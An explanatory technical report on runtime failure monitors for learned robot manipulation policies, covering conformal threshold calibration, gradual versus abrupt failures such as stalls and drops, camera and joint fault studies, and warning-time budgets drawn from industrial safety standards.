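# Gradual task drift and abrupt hazardous failures in learned robot policies

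## What does a runtime failure monitor do, and how is its alarm threshold set?

A learned robot policy is a program that turns camera images, the robot's joint and gripper readings, and often a written instruction into movements. Engineers train it, usually on recordings of people steering a robot through a task, rather than writing its rules by hand. The trained policy can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand. Some failures build slowly, with the arm stalling, repeating a useless motion or drifting out of position. Others take a fraction of a second, as when the gripper drops a cup or the arm hits a shelf. A runtime failure monitor is a second program that runs beside the policy and raises an alarm during the attempt, so the robot can stop, back up or call a person.

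A common rule of thumb is to use alarms based on the current reading for sudden failures, and alarms based on evidence gathered over time for slow ones. Whether this rule holds depends on how the monitor works.

### The control loop

Most current policies predict several actions at once. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the control loop in the form that much later work uses. The policy takes the last few observations, predicts a sequence of future actions (an action chunk), sends only the first part of it to the motors, then observes and predicts again. Chunks keep the motion consistent. For example, a robot pushing a block can pass it on the left or the right, and a policy that draws every action independently may jitter between the two routes. Replanning before the chunk runs out lets the robot respond when the scene changes. One attempt at a task, from the start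 to success, failure or a time limit, is called a rollout.

Policies vary a good deal in how many of their predicted actions they execute before replanning. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) monitored three vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take images and a language instruction and output robot actions. Of these, π0 predicts 50 actions and executes 5, π0-FAST predicts 10 and executes 5, and OpenVLA predicts and executes one at a time. For moving objects, *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that chunks of about one second of motion worked best on two simulated benchmarks, and that replanning more often did not always help. One version of the paper's policy barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so when it replanned early, it received almost the same image, repeated the slow start, and made no progress.

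A monitor that reads only the policy's inputs and outputs gets new data only when the robot calls the policy. For a robot that performs 20 actions a second and executes 15 per chunk, that is every 0.75 seconds.

At each call the monitor computes a failure score, a number that should be higher when the policy is failing. The score may measure how unusual the camera image is or how much two successive action chunks disagree, or it may come from a small classifier on the policy's internal features, as in *SAFE* (2025). It can be instantaneous, depending only on the current call, or accumulated over many steps, for instance as a running sum. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The scores have no natural units, so a distance of 40 in a network's feature space, for example, can only be interpreted by comparing it with the distances seen during ordinary, successful work.

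### Conformal calibration, with 50 rollouts

Conformal calibration uses successful rollouts to set an alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate, and needs no examples of failure. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step. For a target rate of 5%, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the policy until it has produced 50 successful rollouts, and keep these out of the monitor's training.
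2. Compute the failure score at every policy call, and keep only the highest score of each rollout. That leaves 50 numbers.
3. Sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 51 (the number of rollouts plus one) by 0.95. The product is 48.45, which rounds up to 49.
5. Use the 49th smallest number, which is the second highest, as the threshold.

Step 2 makes the method suitable for a monitor that checks repeatedly. A successful rollout has a false alarm if any of its scores crosses the threshold, which happens exactly when its highest score does. The method can therefore use one number per rollout instead of hundreds of readings, each correlated with the one before. When the score accumulates and can only grow, the highest value is the last one, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this fact in its proof of the guarantee.

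Setting the threshold at the 49th value keeps the chance of a false alarm below the target if a new successful rollout comes from the same process as the other 50 and the 51 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new rollout's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top two, which has a 2 in 51 chance, or 3.9%. With the threshold at the 48th value, the chance would be 3 in 51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

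The plain 95% quantile of 50 numbers is also the 48th value, so the "plus one" in step 4 matters. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, uses the uncorrected quantile and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

The calibration set must be large enough for the chosen target. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, calibrated on 19 successful rollouts per task at a 5% target. The formula gives (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, so their threshold was the 19th-lowest peak, which is the highest in the set. With 18 rollouts, the formula still gives rank 19 after rounding up, so no finite threshold carries the 5% guarantee. A 10% target needs only nine rollouts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses about that target,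 setting its threshold at the 90% quantile of the rollout peaks.

The 3.9% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that an engineer might have collected, but an engineer has only one set. If that set contains too few of the high peaks that normal execution sometimes produces, the threshold comes out too low. By the binomial formula, about 28% of sets of 50 rollouts have at most one peak from the top 5% of the true distribution, and the real false-alarm rate then exceeds 5%. With more calibration rollouts, the real rate varies less from set to set.

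### Thresholds that change during the task

A constant threshold has to be higher than any score that normal execution reaches at any point in the task. Suppose the score normally climbs to 8 while the fingers close on an object and stays near 2 while the arm moves through free space. With a threshold of 9, the monitor misses a jump to 7 in free space. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object to fixed thresholds for this reason in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. The usual remedy is a threshold that rises and falls with the normal score over the course of the task.

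The standard example is FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* It has two stages, both using only successful data. The first stage compresses the policy's inputs or outputs into a score. Of the nine scores the team compared, the most consistent was logpZO, one of its own. A network learns to transform observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. The score is the squared length of the noise vector that the network produces for a new observation, and it tends to be higher when the observation is unfamiliar. logpZO uses only the last two observation steps, so it is an instantaneous score.

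The second stage builds the time-varying band.

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ(t) at each time step t, and a typical spread s(t). In most of the experiments s(t) is the largest distance from the mean at that step, after the outlying rollouts have gone.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find its largest excess over the mean, measured in units of s(t).
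4. Take the 95% quantile of these numbers and call it h. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h·s(t).

Step 3 again produces one number per rollout, so the ranking argument still applies. A constant threshold is the special case where μ and s are constant.

Xu and colleagues tested the design on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it does not flag; guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because an engineer has to pick a score before knowing which will do best. logpZO ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons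 and took 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task. STAC, an earlier score that samples 256 action chunks at every step and measures how much they differ from the previous batch, took 1.45 seconds.

When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's original constant threshold with a time-varying band, the average alarm came earlier in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task, it moved from step 352 to step 119. An average rollout there takes 151 steps, so the original alarm came after the task would normally have ended. The paper's weighted accuracy measure, which counts caught failures more heavily where successes are common, rose in five settings and fell in three, once from 0.72 to 0.46.

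A comparison by Huang and colleagues supports this. Their monitor checks whether a short stretch of video follows from the preceding frames and the commanded motion. On scores from the wrist camera, a constant threshold caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful rollouts, while a time-varying band caught 87.5% with no false alarms. On scores from a fixed camera, the band caught 50.6% of failures and raised four false alarms, while the constant threshold caught 46.2% with none. With each camera, the band improved either detection or the number of false alarms and worsened the other. A band also assumes that step 100 of one rollout corresponds to step 100 of another. A robot that works slowly but correctly may reach the grasp late, so the normal peak in its score is compared with a threshold meant for free motion and can raise a false alarm.

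### What the guarantee covers

Both kinds of threshold guarantee that, if a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, the chance of any alarm during it is at most the target rate. The calculation uses no failed rollouts, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the guarantee. Huang and colleagues calibrated two wrist-camera scores from the same learned model in the same way. The score that measured how badly the observed outcome fitted the model caught the 95.6% of failures already mentioned. The score that measured the model's uncertainty about its own forecast came close to never raising an alarm, with no false alarms and 4.1% of failures caught.

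The guarantee on false alarms assumes that conditions match those used for calibration, so it no longer holds when they change. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced a white or gray cleaning towel with a green one. Thresholds calibrated under the original conditions then flagged most rollouts as failures, and with some scores almost every successful rollout triggered an alarm. The successful rollouts were often slow and jittery in these conditions, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Recalibrating in the new setting helped, but this requires successful rollouts from a setting where the policy often fails. In simulation, moving the camera by 10 centimetres degraded the monitor's performance much less, and the original thresholds remained usable.

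Some changes are harder to see. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and operator behavior among the things that shift a robot's data after calibration. One response is to deliberately vary the rollouts used for calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the calibration set. For π0 on a real robot, that step alone raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.45. Raising an alarm on every rollout would have scored 0.73 there, so the monitor was still not useful. With this approach, the guarantee also depends on a guess about which changes the robot will meet.

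### Onset, detection delay and lead time

The false-alarm guarantee is silent on timing too, and for a monitor that is supposed to prevent harm the timing may decide everything. Three moments matter. Take a robot that carries a mug to a shelf:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.0 s | The gripper closes off-center on the mug (onset) |
| 5.0 s | The score crosses the threshold (alarm) |
| 5.8 s | The mug slips out and breaks (harm) |

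Onset is the moment the rollout first departs from normal execution, as judged by an annotator or a rule in the simulator. Detection delay runs from onset to alarm, here 1.0 second. Lead time runs from the alarm to the harmful or irreversible event, here 0.8 seconds. The two add up to the interval between onset and harm, which depends on the failure and not on the monitor. Had the alarm come at 6.0 seconds, the delay would have been 2.0 seconds and the lead time -0.2 seconds, so the monitor would have correctly detected the failure, but only after the mug broke.

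Annotators can disagree about the onset of a failure, and a later mark makes the same alarm look faster. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, had a vision-language model mark the onset in 200 failed simulated rollouts. In 80% of those rollouts, the model's mark was within one action chunk of the manual mark.

Many papers, including FAIL-Detect, instead report the time from the start of the rollout to the alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out that a monitor can make this time short by raising an alarm immediately on every rollout. Huang and colleagues measured from the onset of failure and included computing time. Their wrist-camera monitor took 0.98 seconds on average for the failures it caught.

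When a delay measured from failure onset is negative, the alarm came before the onset, and such alarms are hard to interpret. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the faster of two monitors raised 29 to 38% of its alarms before the simulator's failure onset on two groups of tasks, compared with 7 to 21% for the slower one. Some of those alarms may reflect trouble that the simulator's rule registers late. Others may be false alarms in rollouts that later failed for unrelated reasons, and timing alone cannot distinguish the two.

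## Which failures develop slowly, which happen suddenly, and how common is each?

The time between the start of a failure and any harm depends on the type of failure. Papers on learned policies repeatedly describe the same few types, and most of these leave some trace in the policy's actions.

| Failure | What the robot does | What its actions look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Settles into a nearly fixed pose short of the goal | Close to zero, chunk after chunk |
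| Looping | Repeats a motion that does not work, such as closing the gripper beside a cup | Normal in size, and very similar from one attempt to the next |
| Growing pose error | Moves further and further from where it should be | Ordinary at each step; the error shows only against the object or the intended path |
| Collision | Hits a shelf, another object or itself | Often ordinary until contact, when force readings jump |
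| Drop | Loses an object it was holding | Sometimes an early command to open the gripper, sometimes no change at all |
| Erratic motion | Swings or jerks without advancing the task | Large, with successive chunks that disagree |

Stalling, looping and growing pose error are gradual failures, because their evidence or harm builds over many policy calls. Collisions and drops are abrupt, because the harmful event takes a fraction of a second. Erratic motion is harder to classify, because one violent jerk is abrupt, but an arm that waves for 20 seconds without touching anything mostly wastes time.

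Abrupt failures can be very short. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of camera faults, counts a drop when the robot has securely held an object, both fingers lose contact with it, and it then falls more than 5 centimetres within a tenth of a second. The event lasts at most a quarter of a second from lost contact to the end of that fall. One of the policies tested, π0.5, replans every quarter of a second, so an object can leave the gripper and fall between two policy calls, when many monitors receive no data.

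### Abrupt, incipient and intermittent faults

Fault diagnosis, an older branch of engineering that deals with defects in machines and industrial plants, also sorts faults by timing. The textbook chapter *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* calls a fault abrupt if it changes the system's behavior suddenly, and incipient if it degrades performance gradually. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* adds intermittent faults, which come and go. A loose camera cable is a typical case.

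An abrupt fault happens suddenly but can be any size. For example, a knock that shifts the gripper by two millimetres causes an abrupt fault that is small and permanent.

These terms apply to faults, which are different from failures. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its normal condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. Robot-learning papers use "failure" more loosely, for any attempt that does not complete the task. A fault and the failure it causes can develop at different speeds. Friction in a joint may build up over months, which makes it an incipient fault, but it is practically constant during a one-minute rollout. A camera can freeze in an instant, and the robot may still take several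 seconds to go wrong.

### Three failure modes in 1,500 simulated rollouts

Ma and colleagues had three VLAs attempt each of the ten long tasks in LIBERO-10, a simulated manipulation benchmark, 50 times, for 500 rollouts per policy. Annotators checked every rollout frame by frame for the moment when the robot first clearly deviated from the task, for example by missing the target object, standing idle or moving randomly in free space. If the robot later returned to normal and succeeded, they also marked the moment of recovery, so a successful rollout can contain a stretch labelled as failing.

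Three failure modes recurred. In looping, the robot repeated an ineffective action, such as a grasp that kept missing, and its successive action chunks looked much alike. In stalling, or stagnation, the gripper settled into a nearly fixed pose and the actions shrank toward zero. In erratic motion, the robot made large movements that achieved nothing, and its action chunks agreed poorly with one another.

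π0 tended toward repeated grasps, π0-FAST toward excessive swinging and OpenVLA toward stagnation. Ma and colleagues describe and illustrate these tendencies but give no counts, so the share of π0's failures that were repeated grasps is unknown. Their failure modes do not include collisions or drops. The labelling rule may contribute to this, since it is based on when the robot stopped making progress, and a drop then counts like any other loss of progress.

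The detector that Ma and colleagues built starts from three signals, which it computes from the action chunks:

- c, the average distance between the actions that the previous chunk planned for the coming steps and the actions that the new chunk gives for them;
- r, the average size of all the actions in the chunk;
- r′, the average size of the actions that the robot will execute before replanning.

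Each signal u comes with a moving average, E(t) = 0.8·E(t−1) + 0.2·u(t), and the combined signal is

s = [c + E(c)] + η₁[r + E(r)] + η₂[r′ + E(r′)],

where η₁ and η₂ are weights. Adding the average gives the signal some memory. If c jumps by one unit for a single policy call, its bracket rises by 1.2 and falls back to 0.16 above normal at the next call. If c rises by one unit and stays there, the bracket also starts at 1.2, but reaches 1.67 after five calls and approaches 2.

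Ma and colleagues use the combined signal to pretrain a small network that reads the policy's internal features, not to trigger alarms directly. They rescale the signal to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning failure, and use it as an approximate label. People then label the rollouts on which the network is least certain, up to 15% of those from the three training tasks, and the network is retrained on their labels.

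The approximate labels can be wrong when an arm stalls or loops. A stalled arm produces small actions, and a looping arm can produce chunks that agree well, so if the weights are positive, both failures lower the sum when it should rise. The paper does not test this explanation, but its results partly fit it. Ma and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one; guessing gives 50%. After training on the approximate labels alone, one version of the network reached 71.1% on π0-FAST, which tends to swing, but only 33.7% on π0, which tends to repeat its grasps. On OpenVLA, which tends to stall, it reached 57.1%, a little better than guessing.

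Human labels fixed most of this. The table shows the AUROC for single moments on the seven tasks the detector was not trained on, using the better of its two network types.

| Policy | Failed rollouts (of 500) | Typical failure | New detector | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 93 | Repeated grasps | 90.5% | 76.6% |
| π0-FAST | 193 | Swinging | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| OpenVLA | 231 | Stagnation | 66.5% | 67.7% |

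The gain is large for π0, small for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA on these tasks. The detector reached about 82% on π0 and π0-FAST when telling whole failed rollouts from successful ones, but only 56.1% on OpenVLA, which is close to guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is harder because it outputs one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping predictions to compare. Stalling could also contribute, but the policies differ in too many ways for this experiment to separate the two explanations.

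At the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the detector's alarms came before the average annotated onset. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage, though alarms before onset are hard to interpret.

### Rates on a real robot

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a physical benchmark, reports measured rates of drops and dangerous motion. In about 600 rollouts across four policies, a Franka arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, with 30 seconds per item. The operator did not know which policy was running and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop.

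| Policy | Drops outside the workspace, per operation | Safety stops, per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| ACT | 5.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.9% | 12.2% |

Timeouts were far more common, at 64 to 89% of rollouts depending on the policy.

Drops are counted per operation, which is the placement of one item, while safety stops are counted per rollout, which contains several operations. The listed rates for π0.5 are about equal, but they have different denominators. If each rollout has 4.4 operations, roughly the average number of placements, and drops occur independently, a drop rate of 4.2% per operation would mean at least one drop in about 17% of rollouts, nearly four times the rate of safety stops. The true figure may be lower, because drops probably cluster in difficult rollouts.

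Both columns also depend on what the benchmark records. The drop rate leaves out objects that fell inside the workspace, where the robot might still pick them up. A safety stop shows that an operator judged something dangerous, but not whether it was a collision or erratic motion. The paper's headline table gives different safety-stop rates, from 2.0% for ACT to 18.6% for SmolVLA, so only their rough size is reliable. SmolVLA has the highest rate in both versions.

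A timeout does not show why a rollout ran out of time. The arm may have stalled, repeated a grasp, or searched for an item that had fallen out of reach. It may also have worked correctly but slowly, since even the best policy was about seven times slower per operation than a person steering the same robot. Arkhangelskiy therefore counts timeouts as unfinished work, separately from drops and safety stops. The 64 to 89% is not a measure of how often gradual failure occurs.

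Rates like these depend on the setup. GR00T completed 57.8% of the work when the external camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the workspace, and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. Abrupt failures are rare when a policy nearly always succeeds. In Suh and colleagues' normal comparison runs, with both cameras working, the simulated robots succeeded in about 95 to 99% of rollouts. They dropped objects in 0.7 to 2.0% of rollouts, and contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for a quarter of a second in at most 0.7%.

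Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, reviewed 180 failures from a two-armed robot and from simulation, and classified each by the earliest error that led to it. Misaligned grasps made up 32%, badly timed releases or placements 18%, and drift of the arm's path or of the policy's estimate of the scene 15%. Another 10% came from following the wrong instruction, and the rest from problems such as poor depth perception. When objects had moved from their training positions, two of the four policies brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then failed because of small misalignments, which in one task were less than a centimetre.

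Under this scheme, a dish that slips because the fingers closed off-center counts as a grasp error, not a drop. The percentages therefore describe how failures begin. They cannot be converted into shares of slow and sudden failures, because a misaligned grasp may lead to endless retries or to a broken dish.

### Slow errors with sudden ends, and sudden faults with slow effects

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, produced failures of this mixed kind on purpose. They took scripted tasks in a simulator, shifted or rotated the arm's target pose at one stage, or held the arm still for a while, and kept the cases in which the task then failed. Some of these were delayed failures, in which the task fails several steps after the original error. They give the example of an object that slips while the robot carries it because a small earlier deviation led to a poor grasp. The slip is sudden,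 but its cause was present well before, though not easy to see. Lin and colleagues began collecting corrective actions at the tenth step of each faulty motion because failures are hard to detect any earlier. Since they chose which errors to inject, we cannot tell from the dataset how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

A sudden failure can also come before a slow one. Suppose a robot drops a sponge and its policy continues as if nothing had happened, moving the empty gripper to the pot, opening it, and going back to start again. The drop takes a fraction of a second, but the useless motion can last until the time limit.

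The effects of a sudden hardware fault can build up gradually. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task. While the joint is locked, the arm moves further from the positions in the policy's training data, and after a while the policy can't recover even with a working joint.

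Without a fault, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts. With one joint locked throughout, its success rate ranged from zero to 86.9%, depending on the joint. Jo and colleagues also raised the friction in single joints to 150 times its normal value. The tasks were still physically possible, but success fell to 61.4% on average. In that experiment, the arm responds a little differently to every command from the first step, with no sudden change during the rollout.

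Camera faults show the delay in more detail. Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 and GR00T with one of the robot's two cameras blacked out or frozen, so that a frozen camera kept sending the policy an old image. To see when behavior changed, they compared the direction of the movement commands with that in matching runs with working cameras. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. When the wrist camera froze at the start, the similarity stayed at 0.99 or higher during the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, it was between −0.10 and 0.07, so the commands were by then unrelated to the correct direction. The frozen image is accurate at first and becomes more misleading as the robot moves.

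Freezing the wrist camera's image often led to sudden hazards by the end of a rollout. With π0.5, contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36.0% of rollouts, and at least one joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit in 38.0%. When the image was black instead of frozen, neither happened in any rollout, although the policy still failed in nearly four out of five.

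Suh and colleagues also introduced wrist-camera faults after the gripper had closed. Among policies that did not receive the robot's own joint and gripper state, a black image caused more drops than a frozen one. With a black image, π0.5 dropped objects in 28.7% of rollouts and GR00T in 42.7%, compared with 6.7% for both when the image froze. Policies that received the robot's state dropped objects in at most 6.7% of rollouts with either fault. For GR00T without state input, about half of the difference between the two faults appeared within 2.5 seconds of the fault. The rest appeared after that, so many of the drops were sudden but did not immediately follow the fault.

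On a real WidowX arm, either fault in the wrist camera made π0.5 fail in all ten trials. In simulation, a frozen camera strongly tended to drive joints toward their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

### How fast does the evidence grow, and how fast does the harm arrive?

A failure can start slowly and end in a crash, so it is better described by both how fast the evidence grows and how fast the harm arrives than by a single label, "gradual" or "abrupt".

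| | Harm builds up | Harm comes in an instant |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence grows slowly** | An arm creeps to a halt and loses time | A small offset leads to a poor grasp, and the object slips during transport |
| **Evidence appears at once** | The gripper drops a sponge, and the robot spends a minute moving nothing | The arm hits an obstacle that no camera showed |

The visible type of a failure does not show whether it developed slowly or suddenly, or how common each pattern is. This also applies to the two categories used by the monitor Sentinel, erratic failures and failures of task progression. Two drops can look identical on video even though one followed three seconds of worsening alignment and the other happened without warning.

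A failure can cause harm quickly or slowly depending on the robot and its surroundings, and that speed limits the time available for a response. How quickly evidence of the failure appears, and whether it looks sudden or gradual, depends partly on the score used to monitor the robot. When a wrist camera freezes, a score that compares successive images can react almost immediately, because a moving camera should never deliver the same picture twice. A score based on the direction of the robot's commands would stay near normal for about a second and then rise slowly.

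## How much warning time does each kind of failure allow?

A monitor prevents harm only if it detects the failure, finishes its calculations and leaves the robot enough time to respond:

detection delay + computation + response < time from onset to harm

The mug in the earlier example slipped 1.8 seconds after the gripper closed off-center, and the score crossed its threshold after 1.0 second. If the monitor then needs 0.3 seconds to compute the score and the robot needs 0.6 seconds to set the mug down, the total is 1.9 seconds, and the mug breaks. The condition has a separate term for computation time because researchers often test monitors on recorded rollouts, where an alarm is timestamped with the time of the camera image that triggered it. On a live robot, the same alarm comes later. If the alarm time already includes computation, the lead time only has to be longer than the response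 time.

### The same budget in cars, chemical plants and factories

Safety engineers have used versions of this inequality for decades.

| Field | Time available | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | Fault-tolerant time interval | Fault detection time plus fault reaction time |
| Process plants (IEC 61508 and 61511) | Process safety time | Response time of the safety function |
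| Machinery (ISO 13855) | Time a person needs to reach the hazard | Reaction time of the safeguard plus stopping time of the machine |

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that in cars, the available time is measured from the occurrence of the fault to the hazardous event. A fault can occur well before the onset that an annotator would mark. When a wrist camera froze in Suh and colleagues' simulations, the robot moved almost normally for about a second, so a monitor that detects the frozen camera itself gives about a second more warning than one that waits for abnormal motion.

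*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the automotive terms to networked devices, defines the fault-tolerant interval as the minimum time from fault to failure. Robot-learning papers mostly report averages instead, which can hide the dangerous cases. If harm follows onset by 2 seconds on average but sometimes by only 0.3 seconds, a monitor and response that together take 1 second will be too late for the fastest failures. The safety standards also call for worst-case execution times for computation, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. Machines slow down with age, so Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, advises engineers to choose a response time that will still fit the available time after years of wear.

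*Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives the standard definition for process plants: the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate this time by dividing the difference between the alarm setting and the danger limit by the rate of change. For a gas compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C, a rise of 10 °C per minute would leave four minutes. Their calculation starts at the alarm, not the failure, so the result is a lead time.

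The same division gives the lead time for a drifting robot. If its pose error grows by 2 millimetres per second, an alarm at 4 millimetres comes 3 seconds before the grasp fails at 10 millimetres. Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates in a dynamic simulation because real processes rarely change at a constant rate, and a robot's pose error rarely does either.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), which reproduces the 2010 text of ISO 13855, converts response time into a distance with the formula S = K × T + C. S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard, K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time to detect the person and stop the machine, and C allows for a hand reaching past the sensor. The trade outlet Drives and Controls reports that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 changes the added terms but keeps K × T. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019),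 a robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.85 metres in those 0.53 seconds. If the safeguard also had to wait 0.8 seconds for the next policy call, the person would cover another 1.28 metres.

### A drop, an approach and a stall

A monitor that depends on policy calls may have to wait the full interval between them. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark of computing delays, the control rate is 20 actions per second, so each action lasts 0.05 seconds. At that rate, a policy that executes five actions per chunk, as π0 did in Ma and colleagues' experiments, starts a new call every 0.25 seconds. With 16 actions per chunk, which *TIDAL* (2026) describes as the standard number, the interval is 0.8 seconds. The rate at which a policy supplies actions can be a misleading guide to this interval, as *vla.simd* (2026)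 points out. A policy that delivers 32 actions every half second supplies 64 actions per second but receives new observations only twice per second.

An event can happen at any point between two calls, and *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this affects a policy's reaction time. If the event happens just before a call starts, the reaction takes only the computing time of that call. If it happens just after, the reaction takes a full interval longer. When the policy computes while the robot keeps moving, the reaction time is spread evenly between these limits. With a computing time of 0.1 seconds, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.35 seconds for the short interval and from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds for the long one. A monitor that reads the policy's output has the same delay, plus its own computing time.

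| Case | Time available | Policy calls, one every 0.25 s | Policy calls, one every 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object falls 0.5 m | 0.32 s | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Arm moves at 0.25 m/s toward an obstacle 5 cm away | 0.20 s, less stopping time | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Stalled arm, 30 s before the time limit | 30 s | 120 | 37 or 38 |

An object that falls from height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. That is 0.32 seconds for half a metre and 0.45 seconds for one metre. With the computing time above, the policy's next output arrives before the object lands in about 88% of cases with the short interval and 27% with the long one. Even then, an ordinary arm can't catch the object. A useful alarm therefore has to come before the object leaves the fingers, in response to an earlier sign such as a poor grasp or the first slip.

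*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives 0.25 metres per second as the maximum speed for a robot in manual mode, when a worker may be close by. At that slow speed, the arm covers 5 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

The arm also needs time to stop. The survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) uses a stopping time of 0.1 seconds in an example for the UR10e, a common industrial arm. If the arm slows evenly, it covers 1.25 centimetres while braking. It can therefore travel the first 3.75 centimetres at full speed, which leaves 0.15 seconds for detection. The policy's next output arrives within that time in about 20% of cases with the short interval and 6% with the long one. If the monitor needs more than 0.05 seconds to compute, it is always too late.

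These figures assume that the first evidence appears when the obstacle is 5 centimetres away. If the camera shows the arm heading for a shelf 25 centimetres away, the monitor has one second to react, minus the stopping time. When the evidence appears late, the robot needs a sensor that works independently of the policy calls, such as a force or contact sensor.

If the robot stalls with 30 seconds left before the time limit, the monitor can wait for many policy calls or use a slow check, such as asking a vision-language model whether the task is advancing. It also has to leave time for the response. If another attempt at the grasp takes 12 seconds, the monitor has 18 seconds to decide, which is enough for 22 policy calls at the long interval. It has this much time only if the arm is harmless while it waits. If the arm has stalled while pressing on a glass, the monitor has to act before the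 glass breaks.

Running the policy more often helps most in the approach case. *TIDAL* splits the 16 actions into four rounds and takes a new observation for each, which is every 0.2 seconds at 20 actions per second. Lu and colleagues shorten the computation by producing the first action of a chunk in one sampling step instead of ten. With either change, a robot still has too little time to catch a falling cup.

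### How long does each response take?

| Response | Time needed | Where it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | About 0.1 to 0.5 s | An arm nearing an obstacle | Can topple a walking robot or leave an object slipping |
| Slowing down | Less than a full stop | Weak or uncertain evidence | Delays the harm without removing its cause |
| Retrying | Usually several seconds | Missed grasps, some stalls | The object must still be within reach |
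| Calling a person | Seconds if someone is watching, otherwise minutes | Failures the robot cannot fix | The robot must be safe while it waits |

The time a protective stop takes depends on the robot, its speed and the stopping method. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a UR10e with a touch-sensitive skin took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop completely after detecting contact, and moved 1.5 centimetres in that time.

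Holding a robot arm at its last position can stop it faster than cutting the power. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives 0.4 seconds as the reference stopping time for a robot that loses power. When the controller held the arm at its last position, the arm stopped in less than 0.09 seconds.

Standards classify these methods into stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. In category 1, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains, the robot uses its motors to stop, and in category 2 it does the same, but the power stays on afterwards while a safety system checks that the robot doesn't move. OSHA notes that keeping the power on lets work resume sooner, which suits a learned monitor because some of its alarms will be false.

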